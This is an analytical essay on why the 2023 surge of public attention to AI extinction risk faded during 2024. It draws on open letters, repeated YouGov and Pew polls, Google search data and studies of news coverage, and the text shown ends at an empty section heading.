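# How the 2023 surge of attention to AI risk faded during 2024

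## What happened in 2023, and what it means for attention to fade

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers had argued about it for years before most people heard of it. In the spring of 2023, two open letters and one famous resignation put it on front pages within eleven weeks of the release of a new AI model. A year later the mood had turned. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024), a news story from that May, described the fast release of AI products as "the consensus reality of Silicon Valley". "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may well destroy humanity. In December 2024 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of the doomers, concluded in Techdirt's *2024*, a review of the year, that "AI panic reached a peak and then fell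 down". A reader commented that, if anything, it was higher than before. Neither offered a measurement, and they may have been talking about different things.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a more capable model called GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Capelouto (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’* that it scored higher than ChatGPT on tests such as the bar exam, could analyse images as well as text, and could take in up to 25,000 words. OpenAI was fairly measured in its announcement, which Willison (2023) quoted the same day. It described the model as less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios but showing "human-level performance" on various professional and academic tests.

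The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came next. It was dated 22 March but published on 29 March. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, wrote it in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called on lawmakers to create new regulatory authorities, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm that AI causes, and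 fund safety research.

The letter's demand was narrower than many people thought. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained two days later that other AI research could continue and that people could keep using products already on the market. The letter's reasons were broad, however. The signatories asked about propaganda, lost jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and losing control of civilization. The body of the letter does not use the word "extinction".

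Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the letter's signatories. Few people at the leading AI companies signed. The list also caused some embarrassment because someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed.

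On the day the letter came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained in *Time* why he had not signed it. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) said he respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he believed they understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs and the big chip clusters used for them, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. So by the end of March, newspaper readers could find two quite different proposals that were both described as stopping AI.

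Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, announced on 1 May that he had left Google. He was 75 and had joined the company in 2013, when it bought his start-up. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI and regretted his life's work because he could not see how to stop "bad actors" from misusing it.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks on the same scale. More than 350 people signed it, Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Hinton and Bengio and, this time, the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of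 Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research there and had shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed by that day.

The extinction statement gained this wider support by leaving out any request for a pause, a law or anything else that a government could adopt or refuse. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had not wanted a list of 30 possible interventions, because that "dilutes the message". The center said it aimed to open up discussion and to let experts who worried in private see how many others did too.

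Some media critics thought even this got too little attention. In a newsletter written on the day of the statement, CNN complained that news organisations had treated it as "just another headline", and that some major ones had left it off their homepages. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, introduced it as "yet another warning". The next morning's British papers only partly fit the complaint. According to BBC News' *Newspaper headlines*, *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* both led with the warning, while several other papers led with a row over Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages and the Covid-19 inquiry. CNN's writer gave an impression without counting stories, so the newsletter is poor evidence of how much coverage there was, but it does show that people who took the risk seriously were already unhappy with the coverage in the week that others would later remember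 as the height of the panic.

Official action followed in the autumn. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and governments met at Bletchley Park in England at the start of November. European Union negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December, a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and the company took him back.

### Concern, salience and attention

Three things could have faded after that, and they need separate names.

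*Concern* is how worried people tell pollsters they are about a risk. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future.

*Salience* is how much people think about a subject without being prompted, or how high it ranks among the issues they care about most. The 61 percent figure doesn't measure salience, because someone can agree that AI threatens humanity when a pollster asks and then not think about it again.

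*Attention* is what people and media do about a subject. News stories, internet searches and parliamentary hearings all count.

An invented example shows how concern, salience and attention can change by different amounts. A town of 1,000 adults lies below an old dam, and in April an engineer warns that the dam may burst. A pollster asks every adult to name the town's biggest problem, and 250 name the dam. When she asks whether they are worried about the dam, 600 say yes. The local paper prints 40 stories about it that month. A year later nobody has repaired the dam or refuted the engineer, but the town's only school is about to close. The pollster asks the same questions again. 600 people still say they are worried about the dam, but only 50 call it the biggest problem, and the paper prints four stories about it that month. Concern is unchanged, salience has fallen by four-fifths, and attention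 has fallen by nine-tenths.

The distinction helps separate possible causes of the fade. If the townspeople had decided that the engineer was wrong, the 600 should have shrunk, but if they had only started talking about the school instead of the dam, the number could have stayed the same. Steady concern in the polls would therefore count against any explanation in which the public changed its mind about AI, but would be consistent with the public having been distracted by other topics. Attention can also stay high while concern drops, as when a newspaper mocks the engineer every day.

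### The proposed causes and how to test them

Commentators have offered many explanations for the fade. Deepfakes, elections and jobs may have drawn attention to more immediate problems. The crisis at OpenAI may have discredited the people who urged caution, and the resignations there in 2024 may have done too little to restore their standing. New products may have disappointed, making progress seem to have stalled. AI safety may have become a partisan issue in the United States. Industry fought regulation, most visibly SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest models. The executive order and the AI Act may have made the problem look solved. Later summits turned towards economic opportunity, and AI safety organisations may have stopped talking about extinction. Weiss-Blatt argues that doomers overreached by frightening lawmakers into strict rules that the lawmakers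 then regretted.

Most of these are plausible, which makes it easy to believe all of them. Three tests help to sort them.

Some proposed causes of the decline came too late to explain its start. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but Axios was already describing a loss of interest in May. The signs of regret over the AI Act that Weiss-Blatt cites date from August 2024 onwards, and they concern regulation, which is not quite the same as public interest in the risk. Timing also limits how much the charge of hype can explain, because critics made it as soon as the extinction statement appeared. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group critical of the large AI companies, called the statement "self-serving hype". A week later, Columbia Journalism Review noted that industry leaders had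 a credibility problem because they were warning of a technology they were still pushing forward. If such doubts drove the later decline, they must have spread in the meantime, and that would need evidence.

Most of the proposed causes work through an intermediate step. For example, if the executive order calmed the public, a fair number of people must have heard of it and thought it would work, and a pollster could have found them. If nobody can find the intermediate step, the match in dates is only a coincidence.

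One way to test a proposed cause is to look at a comparable case where it was absent. If the American presidential campaign pushed AI risk off the agenda, coverage should have held up better in countries that had no national election in 2024. Such comparisons are still useful, though they will always be rough here because the same English-language news and the same products reached most of the world at once.

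### The ordinary return to normal

One explanation is that attention faded without any special event to cause it. Coverage of nearly any subject rises when something happens and then falls, because editors want what is new, and a warning is less new each time someone repeats it. Reporters were already treating AI warnings as familiar during the surge. The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023), from the day after Hinton's announcement, opens with the remark that sounding alarms about AI had become "a popular pastime". Signing of the pause letter seems to have slowed in the same way. On 31 March Akhil put the number of signatories at over 30,000, and the institute's page now lists 31,810. The two counts may not be comparable, since the institute was still removing false names, but taken at face value they mean that almost everyone who signed did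 so within days.

There is also a selection effect. People ask about the decline after the spring of 2023 because that spring was exceptional. Almost anything measured from its highest point looks lower later, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

A simple model gives an idea of how much a return to normal could account for. Let attention *t* weeks after the peak be

A(t) = b + s × (1/2)^(t/h)

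where *b* is the normal level, *s* is the size of the surge on top of it, and *h* is the time in which half of the remaining surge disappears. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the normal level is 10 stories a week, the surge adds 90, and half of it goes every four weeks. The count starts at 100. After eight weeks it is 32.5, and after 24 weeks it is about 11. Twenty-four weeks from the extinction statement is mid-November 2023, just before the OpenAI board crisis. On these invented numbers, attention would have lost almost nine-tenths of its height before most of the proposed causes had even occurred.

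Real coverage is more uneven than this, and only a count of stories could justify assuming a four-week half-life for AI risk. But the model provides a baseline for testing other explanations. We can credit another cause only where coverage departs from the expected curve. A sudden drop after attention had levelled off would be such a departure, and so would a fall below the level before GPT-4. Perhaps the most informative departure would be a new event as weighty as Hinton's resignation that drew far less coverage, because fresh news normally starts the cycle again.

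The normal level of coverage can also change. If coverage in 2024 settled well above its 2022 level, the surge had ended but the subject was still getting more coverage than before it. "Faded" would then mean only that coverage had fallen from its peak.

The model describes attention and predicts much less about concern. People can stay worried about a danger after newspapers stop covering it, though some of the worry that headlines cause may fade when the headlines do. A large drop in concern would therefore need a further explanation. Attention could also peak again after returning to normal. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. The call has drawn 134,015 signatures,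 more than four times as many as the pause letter. People who sign such calls are mostly already convinced, so the figure is weak evidence about the general public, but it fits better with interest having been interrupted than with the public having considered the warning in 2024 and rejected it for good.

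## What repeated polls show about public worry

If Americans had considered the 2023 warnings and rejected them, fewer should have told pollsters a year later that they were worried. Checking this requires asking similar samples the same question at different dates, and few polls do so. Our World in Data, a research site that charts long-run trends, notes that most surveys about AI cover only a single point in time.

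The most useful series of polls on human extinction comes from the polling company YouGov. On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter came out, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In all, 46 percent were concerned, 19 percent very and 27 percent somewhat. YouGov has repeated the question several times since.

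| Date of poll | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 39% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
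| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points in twenty months, then regained nearly all of that loss over the next sixteen. YouGov's September 2026 report *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern at 61 percent among liberals, up from 42 percent in 2023, and 44 percent among conservatives, down from 45 percent. Unless concern has fallen sharply among moderates, the national total is now above its 2023 level.

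### Sampling error and the timing of the fall

A poll of a thousand people gives a slightly different answer each time, even if nobody in the country changes their mind. For two separate polls with results *p₁* and *p₂* and sample sizes *n₁* and *n₂*, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between them is

M = 1.96 × k × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The factor *k* accounts for weighting. YouGov counts some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, which makes the result less precise. For its spring 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) reports weights with a standard deviation of 0.809 around a mean of one, so *k* is √(1 + 0.809²), or about 1.29. This gives a margin of 3.8 points for a single poll of 1,099 people, the same as YouGov published. The calculations below assume that the weights in the other polls were about as uneven.

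For April 2023 and December 2024, the first term under the root is 0.46 × 0.54 / 20,810, or about 0.000012, and the second is 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,110, or about 0.000208. The square root of their sum is 0.0148, and multiplying by 1.96 and 1.29 gives a margin of 3.7 points. The ten-point fall is far larger than this margin, but changes over shorter periods are much less certain.

| Comparison | Change in points | Margin of error |
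|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to December 2024 | −10 | ±3.7 |
| April 2023 to November 2023 | −3 | ±2.9 |
| November 2023 to March 2024 | −4 | ±4.7 |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | −7 | ±3.9 |
| March 2024 to December 2024 | −3 | ±5.2 |
| December 2024 to June 2025 | +7 | ±5.2 |

The fall in concern and its later recovery were both real, but the three-point drop between March and December 2024 could easily be noise. The true change could have been anything from a fall of eight points to a rise of two. Seven points of the ten-point fall had already happened by mid-March 2024, almost eight months before the presidential election.

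The "not sure" answers make it harder to date the fall in concern, but I think most of it happened in 2023. In the first April poll, 40 percent were not very or not at all concerned and 13 percent were unsure. In November, YouGov (2023) found 47 percent unconcerned, and the share "not at all concerned" had risen from 17 to 23 percent, a change well outside the margin of error. In YouGov's March 2024 survey, the unsure share rose from 11 to about 17 percent, while the unconcerned share fell to 44 percent and the concerned share also fell.

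Excluding respondents who were unsure, 53 percent were concerned in April 2023, 48 percent that November and 47 percent in March 2024. The share fell to 43 percent in March 2025, then rose to 54 percent in spring 2026. On this measure, more than half of the decline had happened by 20 November 2023.

The fall in concern began before 2024, so the election campaign, that year's resignations at OpenAI and the fight over SB 1047 can't have started it, though they could have deepened it or delayed the recovery. An ordinary return to normal fits the early part of the fall better, but other explanations are possible because the series has a gap between April and November 2023. Concern may have climbed after the extinction statement on 30 May and then dropped from a higher point than anyone measured.

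### How the questions shaped the answers

People immediately noticed a flaw in the first April poll. The question about extinction came last of three, after respondents had said how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence and had read about technology leaders who wanted a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". The earlier questions might well have led respondents to say they were concerned about extinction.

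YouGov ran a new poll within days that addressed some of the criticism. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the one about extinction. It first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause and how much that worried people, then asked about AI alongside eight other threats. The 10 percent of respondents who thought it impossible for AI to end humanity skipped the question about concern. The total who were concerned was again 46 percent.

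The changed order therefore made little difference, although an effect of up to about four points could have gone undetected in a sample of a thousand. The follow-up is also a better starting point for the series because it covered adult citizens, as has every YouGov poll on the question since March 2024, while the first poll covered all adults. Measured from the follow-up, the fall to December 2024 is still ten points, with a margin of error of 5.4 points.

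Results for the pause question were different. In the first poll, 69 percent supported a six-month pause. In the follow-up, YouGov randomly assigned respondents to one of three wordings. Support was 61 percent with the original wording, 57 percent with no arguments on either side, and 60 percent with a version that also quoted critics of the letter. The wording barely mattered, but support under the original wording was eight points lower about a week later. YouGov points out that the first poll came shortly after the letter's release. Only about a third of the follow-up sample saw the original wording, which puts the eight-point drop just outside the margin of error. It is at best a hint of how fast a reaction to the news can fade.

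The 46 percent figure does not show that nearly half the country expects AI to kill everyone. The wording "How concerned are you about the possibility" is ambiguous, since people may be concerned because they think the event is likely or because it would be terrible if it happened. In the April follow-up, 25 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. AI ranked fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent).

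Before the same poll mentioned any particular cause, 43 percent of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. A larger share, 46 percent, were concerned about AI causing it, even though AI is only one of the ways the human race could end. YouGov treats this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more convincing than the general category that contains it. The same thing may have happened in early 2026. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That spring, 45 percent were concerned that AI would, though the difference is within sampling error.

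Naming AI probably inflates the level of worry, but it does so in every poll, so the changes are more reliable than the level. The same reasoning applies to YouGov's sampling, which draws on people who have signed up to its panel. No margin of error covers the ways these people may differ from everyone else, but if the panel is more anxious than the country, it presumably was in both 2023 and 2024.

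In April 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. This is evidence against the idea that people calmed down simply by getting to know the technology. By December 2024, YouGov found that 59 percent of Americans used AI tools at least occasionally, up from 51 percent in March. If using AI had the same effect on the new users, concern should have risen. Either the new users were less worried than the early users, or the early users became less worried, and the published totals don't show which.

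### Worry about AI in general

YouGov's series begins during the surge, so it has no baseline. A 2022 poll might have found the same 36 percent that YouGov found in December 2024. Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, has readings from before the surge. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the whole series.

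| Date of survey | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

The more-concerned share rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has stayed near that level since. The latest survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small changes since 2023 mean very little. The 2021 question described AI in slightly different words. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, write that Americans have become increasingly worried over the years. That is true of the whole period, but nearly all of the national increase came before August 2023, while concern among young adults kept rising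 afterwards.

Pew's figure for public worry about AI was 51 percent in August 2024. If the alarm of spring 2023 had worn off within a few months, the figure should have fallen back to near 38 percent.

The contrast with YouGov more likely reflects the subject of the questions than differences between the two pollsters and their panels. Pew asks about AI in daily life, and a person can stop thinking about extinction and still dislike what AI is doing to the internet or to their job. YouGov also asks people to pick words for how they feel about advances in AI, and those answers hardly moved either. 49 percent picked "concerned" in March 2024, 46 percent in December 2024, and 47 percent in both March 2025 and spring 2026. So the same company found steady unease about AI in general while fear of extinction dipped and came back.

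A further YouGov question falls between the two. It asks what effects AI will have on society.

| Date of poll | Negative effects | Positive effects |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 42% | 27% |
| December 2024 | 34% | 35% |
| March 2025 | 40% | 30% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 26% |
| Spring 2026 | 46% | 31% |

Here the figure fell eight points during 2024, more than the margin of 5.2, so Americans did become more hopeful about AI that year. But YouGov found pessimists ahead again by March 2025, and in late June YouGov (2025) reported that both this figure and concern about extinction had risen.

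It is harder to say whether expectations had also worsened before March 2024. YouGov compared its 42 percent with 35 percent in June 2023, but the earlier question was about effects AI was already having. In December 2024 YouGov asked both questions, and 28 percent thought AI had already had a negative effect while 34 percent expected one. The change of tense alone made a six-point difference, nearly as much as the apparent seven-point rise.

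Gallup (2026), in a survey it runs with Bentley University, also found that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years, before worsening in 2026. YouGov's respondents had become more negative earlier, by the first half of 2025, but both pollsters found that Americans became more positive about AI for a while after 2023.

I read the dip in fear of extinction as part of a milder general mood about AI more than as a rejection of the extinction argument. Expectations about AI's effect on society improved during the year when concern about extinction was lowest, and someone who had considered and rejected that argument would have had no particular reason to expect better things of AI in other respects. Polls that don't follow the same people over time can't settle the question, though.

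### The high readings of September 2026

In September 2026 warnings about AI were front-page news again, and pollsters published totals well above any in YouGov's national series. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a poll of 2,064 adults commissioned by Politico and conducted between 13 and 15 September, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Politico added these figures together and reported that 63 percent say AI could destroy humanity one day, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

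Neither Quinnipiac's total nor Politico's is directly comparable with YouGov's 46 or 36 percent. It is easier to agree that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end" of the human race, and Politico's majority depends on people who chose the word "moderate". The polls also differ in how many people were undecided. Only 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents took no position, compared with 18 percent of YouGov's in spring 2026. Excluding them raises YouGov's figure to 54 percent and Quinnipiac's to 74, which closes more than a quarter of the gap. Loosely worded questions produced large majorities in 2023 too, such as the 61 percent that the Center for AI Safety cited in its press release that May.

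Answers to questions that pollsters had asked before changed much less that month. Quinnipiac also asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, reported that 55 percent expected more harm in March, up 11 points in a year. In September, 53 percent did. A September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people found that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With a sample that size, the increase could be chance. The recovery in concern since 2024 is therefore well supported, but most of the evidence for a sudden leap in September comes from questions that pollsters had not asked before.

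Most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worry about people using the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52 percent were more concerned about harm by humans using AI and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents.

### Concern without salience

All of these questions measure concern and not salience, and the two can differ widely. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Some 25 percent of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

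Taken together, the three figures imply that voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to name it as a top issue. Out of every 1,000 voters, 270 thought extinction likely, and 250 of those didn't rank AI among their top issues, so 20 did, or about 7 percent. Altogether 60 voters ranked AI that high, so the other 40 came from the remaining 730 voters, or about 5 percent of them. Because the figures are rounded to whole percentages, the true difference could be zero.

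"Don't care" in the headline is a bit strong, because a voter who can pick only two issues can care about AI and still choose prices and health care. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it affect their own lives. That would also explain how concern could return almost to its 2023 level by spring 2026 without making AI a leading issue for many voters.

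Polls can find less fear of AI when they ask people to compare it with other threats, even when extinction is the only subject. In August, YouGov (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three likeliest causes of human extinction, and 16 percent chose robots or AI, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war and 22 percent for a meteor or asteroid. Less than two months earlier, 43 percent had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

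No poll seems to have asked Americans in 2023 and 2024 to rank AI among the issues that mattered most to them. The answers about concern are compatible with the share who put it near the top falling from, say, 12 percent to 3 percent in those years, or never rising above 3 percent.

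## What counts of news stories and searches show

Searches and news stories measure attention more directly than polls do, because people search and editors publish without being prompted. Researchers have counted both, but most of their counts stop in 2023. These counts show the surge clearly and roughly when attention began to fall, but attention during 2024 is much harder to measure.

### Google searches up to late 2023

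The best evidence on the early fall comes from an analysis of Google search data that someone working in AI governance posted online in late 2023. Critics of the extinction statement, including Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had argued since that summer that talk of existential risk drew attention and money away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms. Their opponents replied that there was room for both concerns. The author wanted to test the critics' claim and complained that hardly anyone on either side had looked at data.

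The analysis compared search interest in existential risk from 1 January 2022 onwards with interest in 14 other topics: four issues (algorithmic bias, AI ethics, copyright and lethal autonomous weapons), five critics of the AI industry and five organisations. The author standardised each series to show how far interest in a topic was above or below that topic's own average. The results therefore show when interest in each topic rose and fell, but not whether more people searched for copyright than for existential risk.

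ChatGPT complicates any comparison, because it made people search more for almost everything connected with AI. The author therefore assumed that interest in AI generally affects both interest in existential risk and interest in each of the other topics. In its simplest form, such a model is

Y = β × X + γ × G + u

where *Y* is search interest in the other topic, *X* is interest in existential risk, *G* is interest in AI generally, and *u* is everything else. The number that matters is *β*, the change in the other topic, in standard deviations, when interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation and interest in AI stays the same. If existential risk were a distraction, *β* would be negative.

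The table below shows seven of the 14 results. Its last column compares the period after the surge with the period between ChatGPT's launch and the surge.

| Search topic | Estimated effect (β) | 95% interval | Change after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender, linguist and AI critic | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
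| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Meredith Whittaker, AI critic | +0.1 | −0.06 to 0.35 | +0.6 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

For ten of the 14 topics, the interval includes zero. Of the other four effects, two are positive and two are negative, and all are fairly small. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations takes a topic from its 50th percentile to its 62nd. The author considered copyright the only topic that might have been harmed, but noted that people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The interval for AI ethics is also just below zero. That could easily be luck, since with 14 independent comparisons there is about an even chance that at least one interval will exclude zero even if there are no real effects.

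The author, who admitted to being closer to the camp that worries about existential risk, called the evidence weak. The model assumes that only general interest in AI affects both series, which is certainly false. One check gave roughly the expected result. Interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who all warn about it, but not for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

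Another limitation is that the model estimates whether existential risk took attention from copyright, whereas explaining the fade would require copyright, or some other topic, to have taken attention from existential risk. Either effect would produce a similar negative *β*. The small effects give no sign of a strong trade-off in either direction, but experiments on crowding out can test this more directly.

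The author remarked, almost in passing, that if any group had suffered since the spring, it was AI safety advocates and existential risk itself, "by regressing back to the mean". This is the author's most useful observation for dating the fade, although the author gives no figure for the drop. It suggests that existential risk may no longer have been attracting enough attention to distract people from other issues.

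Search interest had therefore fallen back before the end of 2023, so nothing that began in 2024 can have started the drop. The same is true of the fall in concern that YouGov measured. The Biden executive order, the Bletchley summit and the OpenAI board crisis all took place between 30 October and late November, too late to explain much of a decline in searches that was already visible when the author was writing.

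A return to normal fits this timing well, as does any cause already at work in the summer of 2023, such as the suspicion that AI companies were exaggerating the danger to advertise their products. But searches measure curiosity more than worry. Someone who looked up "existential risk" in May 2023 had no need to look it up again in October, even if they were still frightened.

### News coverage during the surge

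Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, based in the United States, Britain and India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. The researchers also describe the increase as tenfold, but the averages work out to a little over sixfold.

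To see how the language changed, the researchers used software that labels each sentence with "frames", the kinds of situation its words describe. For example, a sentence about artists warning against AI images contains a warning frame. After the launch, warnings tripled as a share of the frames in sentences mentioning AI. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

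Two of the researchers also read 400 sentences containing such frames, half from before the launch and half from after it. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Most of the increase came from specific abuses such as email fraud. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to 28 percent of the later sentences by one researcher's count and 30.5 percent by the other's. Extinction would mostly fall into this vaguer group, which made up less than half of the sentences in which AI was the danger. So even during the surge, news that presented AI as a danger was more likely to be about a specific abuse than about extinction.

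The sample ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it shows the rise in attention but not the fall. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers a longer period. It sorts by topic 24,827 English-language articles about generative AI published from January 2018 to 18 November 2023. Stories about regulation and security jumped in the week of 7 May 2023, which the paper suggests was because the White House had met the heads of technology companies on 4 May. Hinton's departure from Google, announced on 1 May, could also have contributed.

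Articles about regulation and security made up 16 percent of the total, behind the 19 percent about companies developing the technology. This topic is the closest in the study to existential risk, but it is a poor substitute because it also includes phishing and other cyberattacks. Overall, 66 percent of the articles were neutral in tone, 28 percent were positive and about 6 percent were negative. The press was probably less calm than these figures suggest, because more than 3,000 of the items came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute press releases, and companies seldom emphasize a product's dangers when they announce it.

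Opinion pages gave long-term dangers more space, at least in Sweden. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to 25 October 2023 and found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three academics read these 74 and judged whether risk was part of the core argument. They classified 11 as long-term risk (including existential threats and other hypothetical scenarios), 31 as short-term risk and 32 as no risk. All three kinds became more frequent from January 2023, but pieces on short-term risks increased much more than those on long-term ones.

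The long-term warnings came from very few people. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces, and people in industry, alone or with academics, wrote the other three. Politicians and campaign groups wrote none. One mathematician wrote four of the pieces. When so few people write about a subject, it can disappear from the opinion pages because one of them moves on to another, even if the public and the other experts haven't changed their views. A national debate as small as Sweden's is therefore weak evidence of why attention faded worldwide.

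### Fewer stories or a smaller share

The number of stories about existential risk and their share of all AI coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a newspaper prints 200 stories about AI in June 2023, and 20 of them, or 10 percent, are about existential risk. By June 2024, AI has spread into schools, offices and elections, and the paper prints 500 stories about it that month. Here are three possibilities for how many of those are about existential risk.

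| Stories about existential risk in June 2024 | Change in number | Share of AI stories | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | up by half | 6% | down by two-fifths |
| 20 | none | 4% | down by three-fifths |
| 10 | down by half | 2% | down by four-fifths |

The share falls in every row, even when the newspaper prints more about existential risk than before. The number of stories indicates how often readers come across the warning, while the share indicates how prominent it is among the topics they associate with AI. A falling share may be what people notice when they say that interest in a subject has faded. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote in Techdirt that AI panic had fallen, and the reader who disagreed could both have been right if she had the share in mind and the reader had the number.

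The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found a strong increase in reporting on AI. In data from Ryazanov and colleagues, 37.7 percent of 132 articles a month, or about 50, contained language of danger before ChatGPT. Afterwards it was 44.8 percent of 842, or about 377. The share grew by less than a fifth, while the number of such articles grew more than sevenfold.

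### Counts that reach 2024

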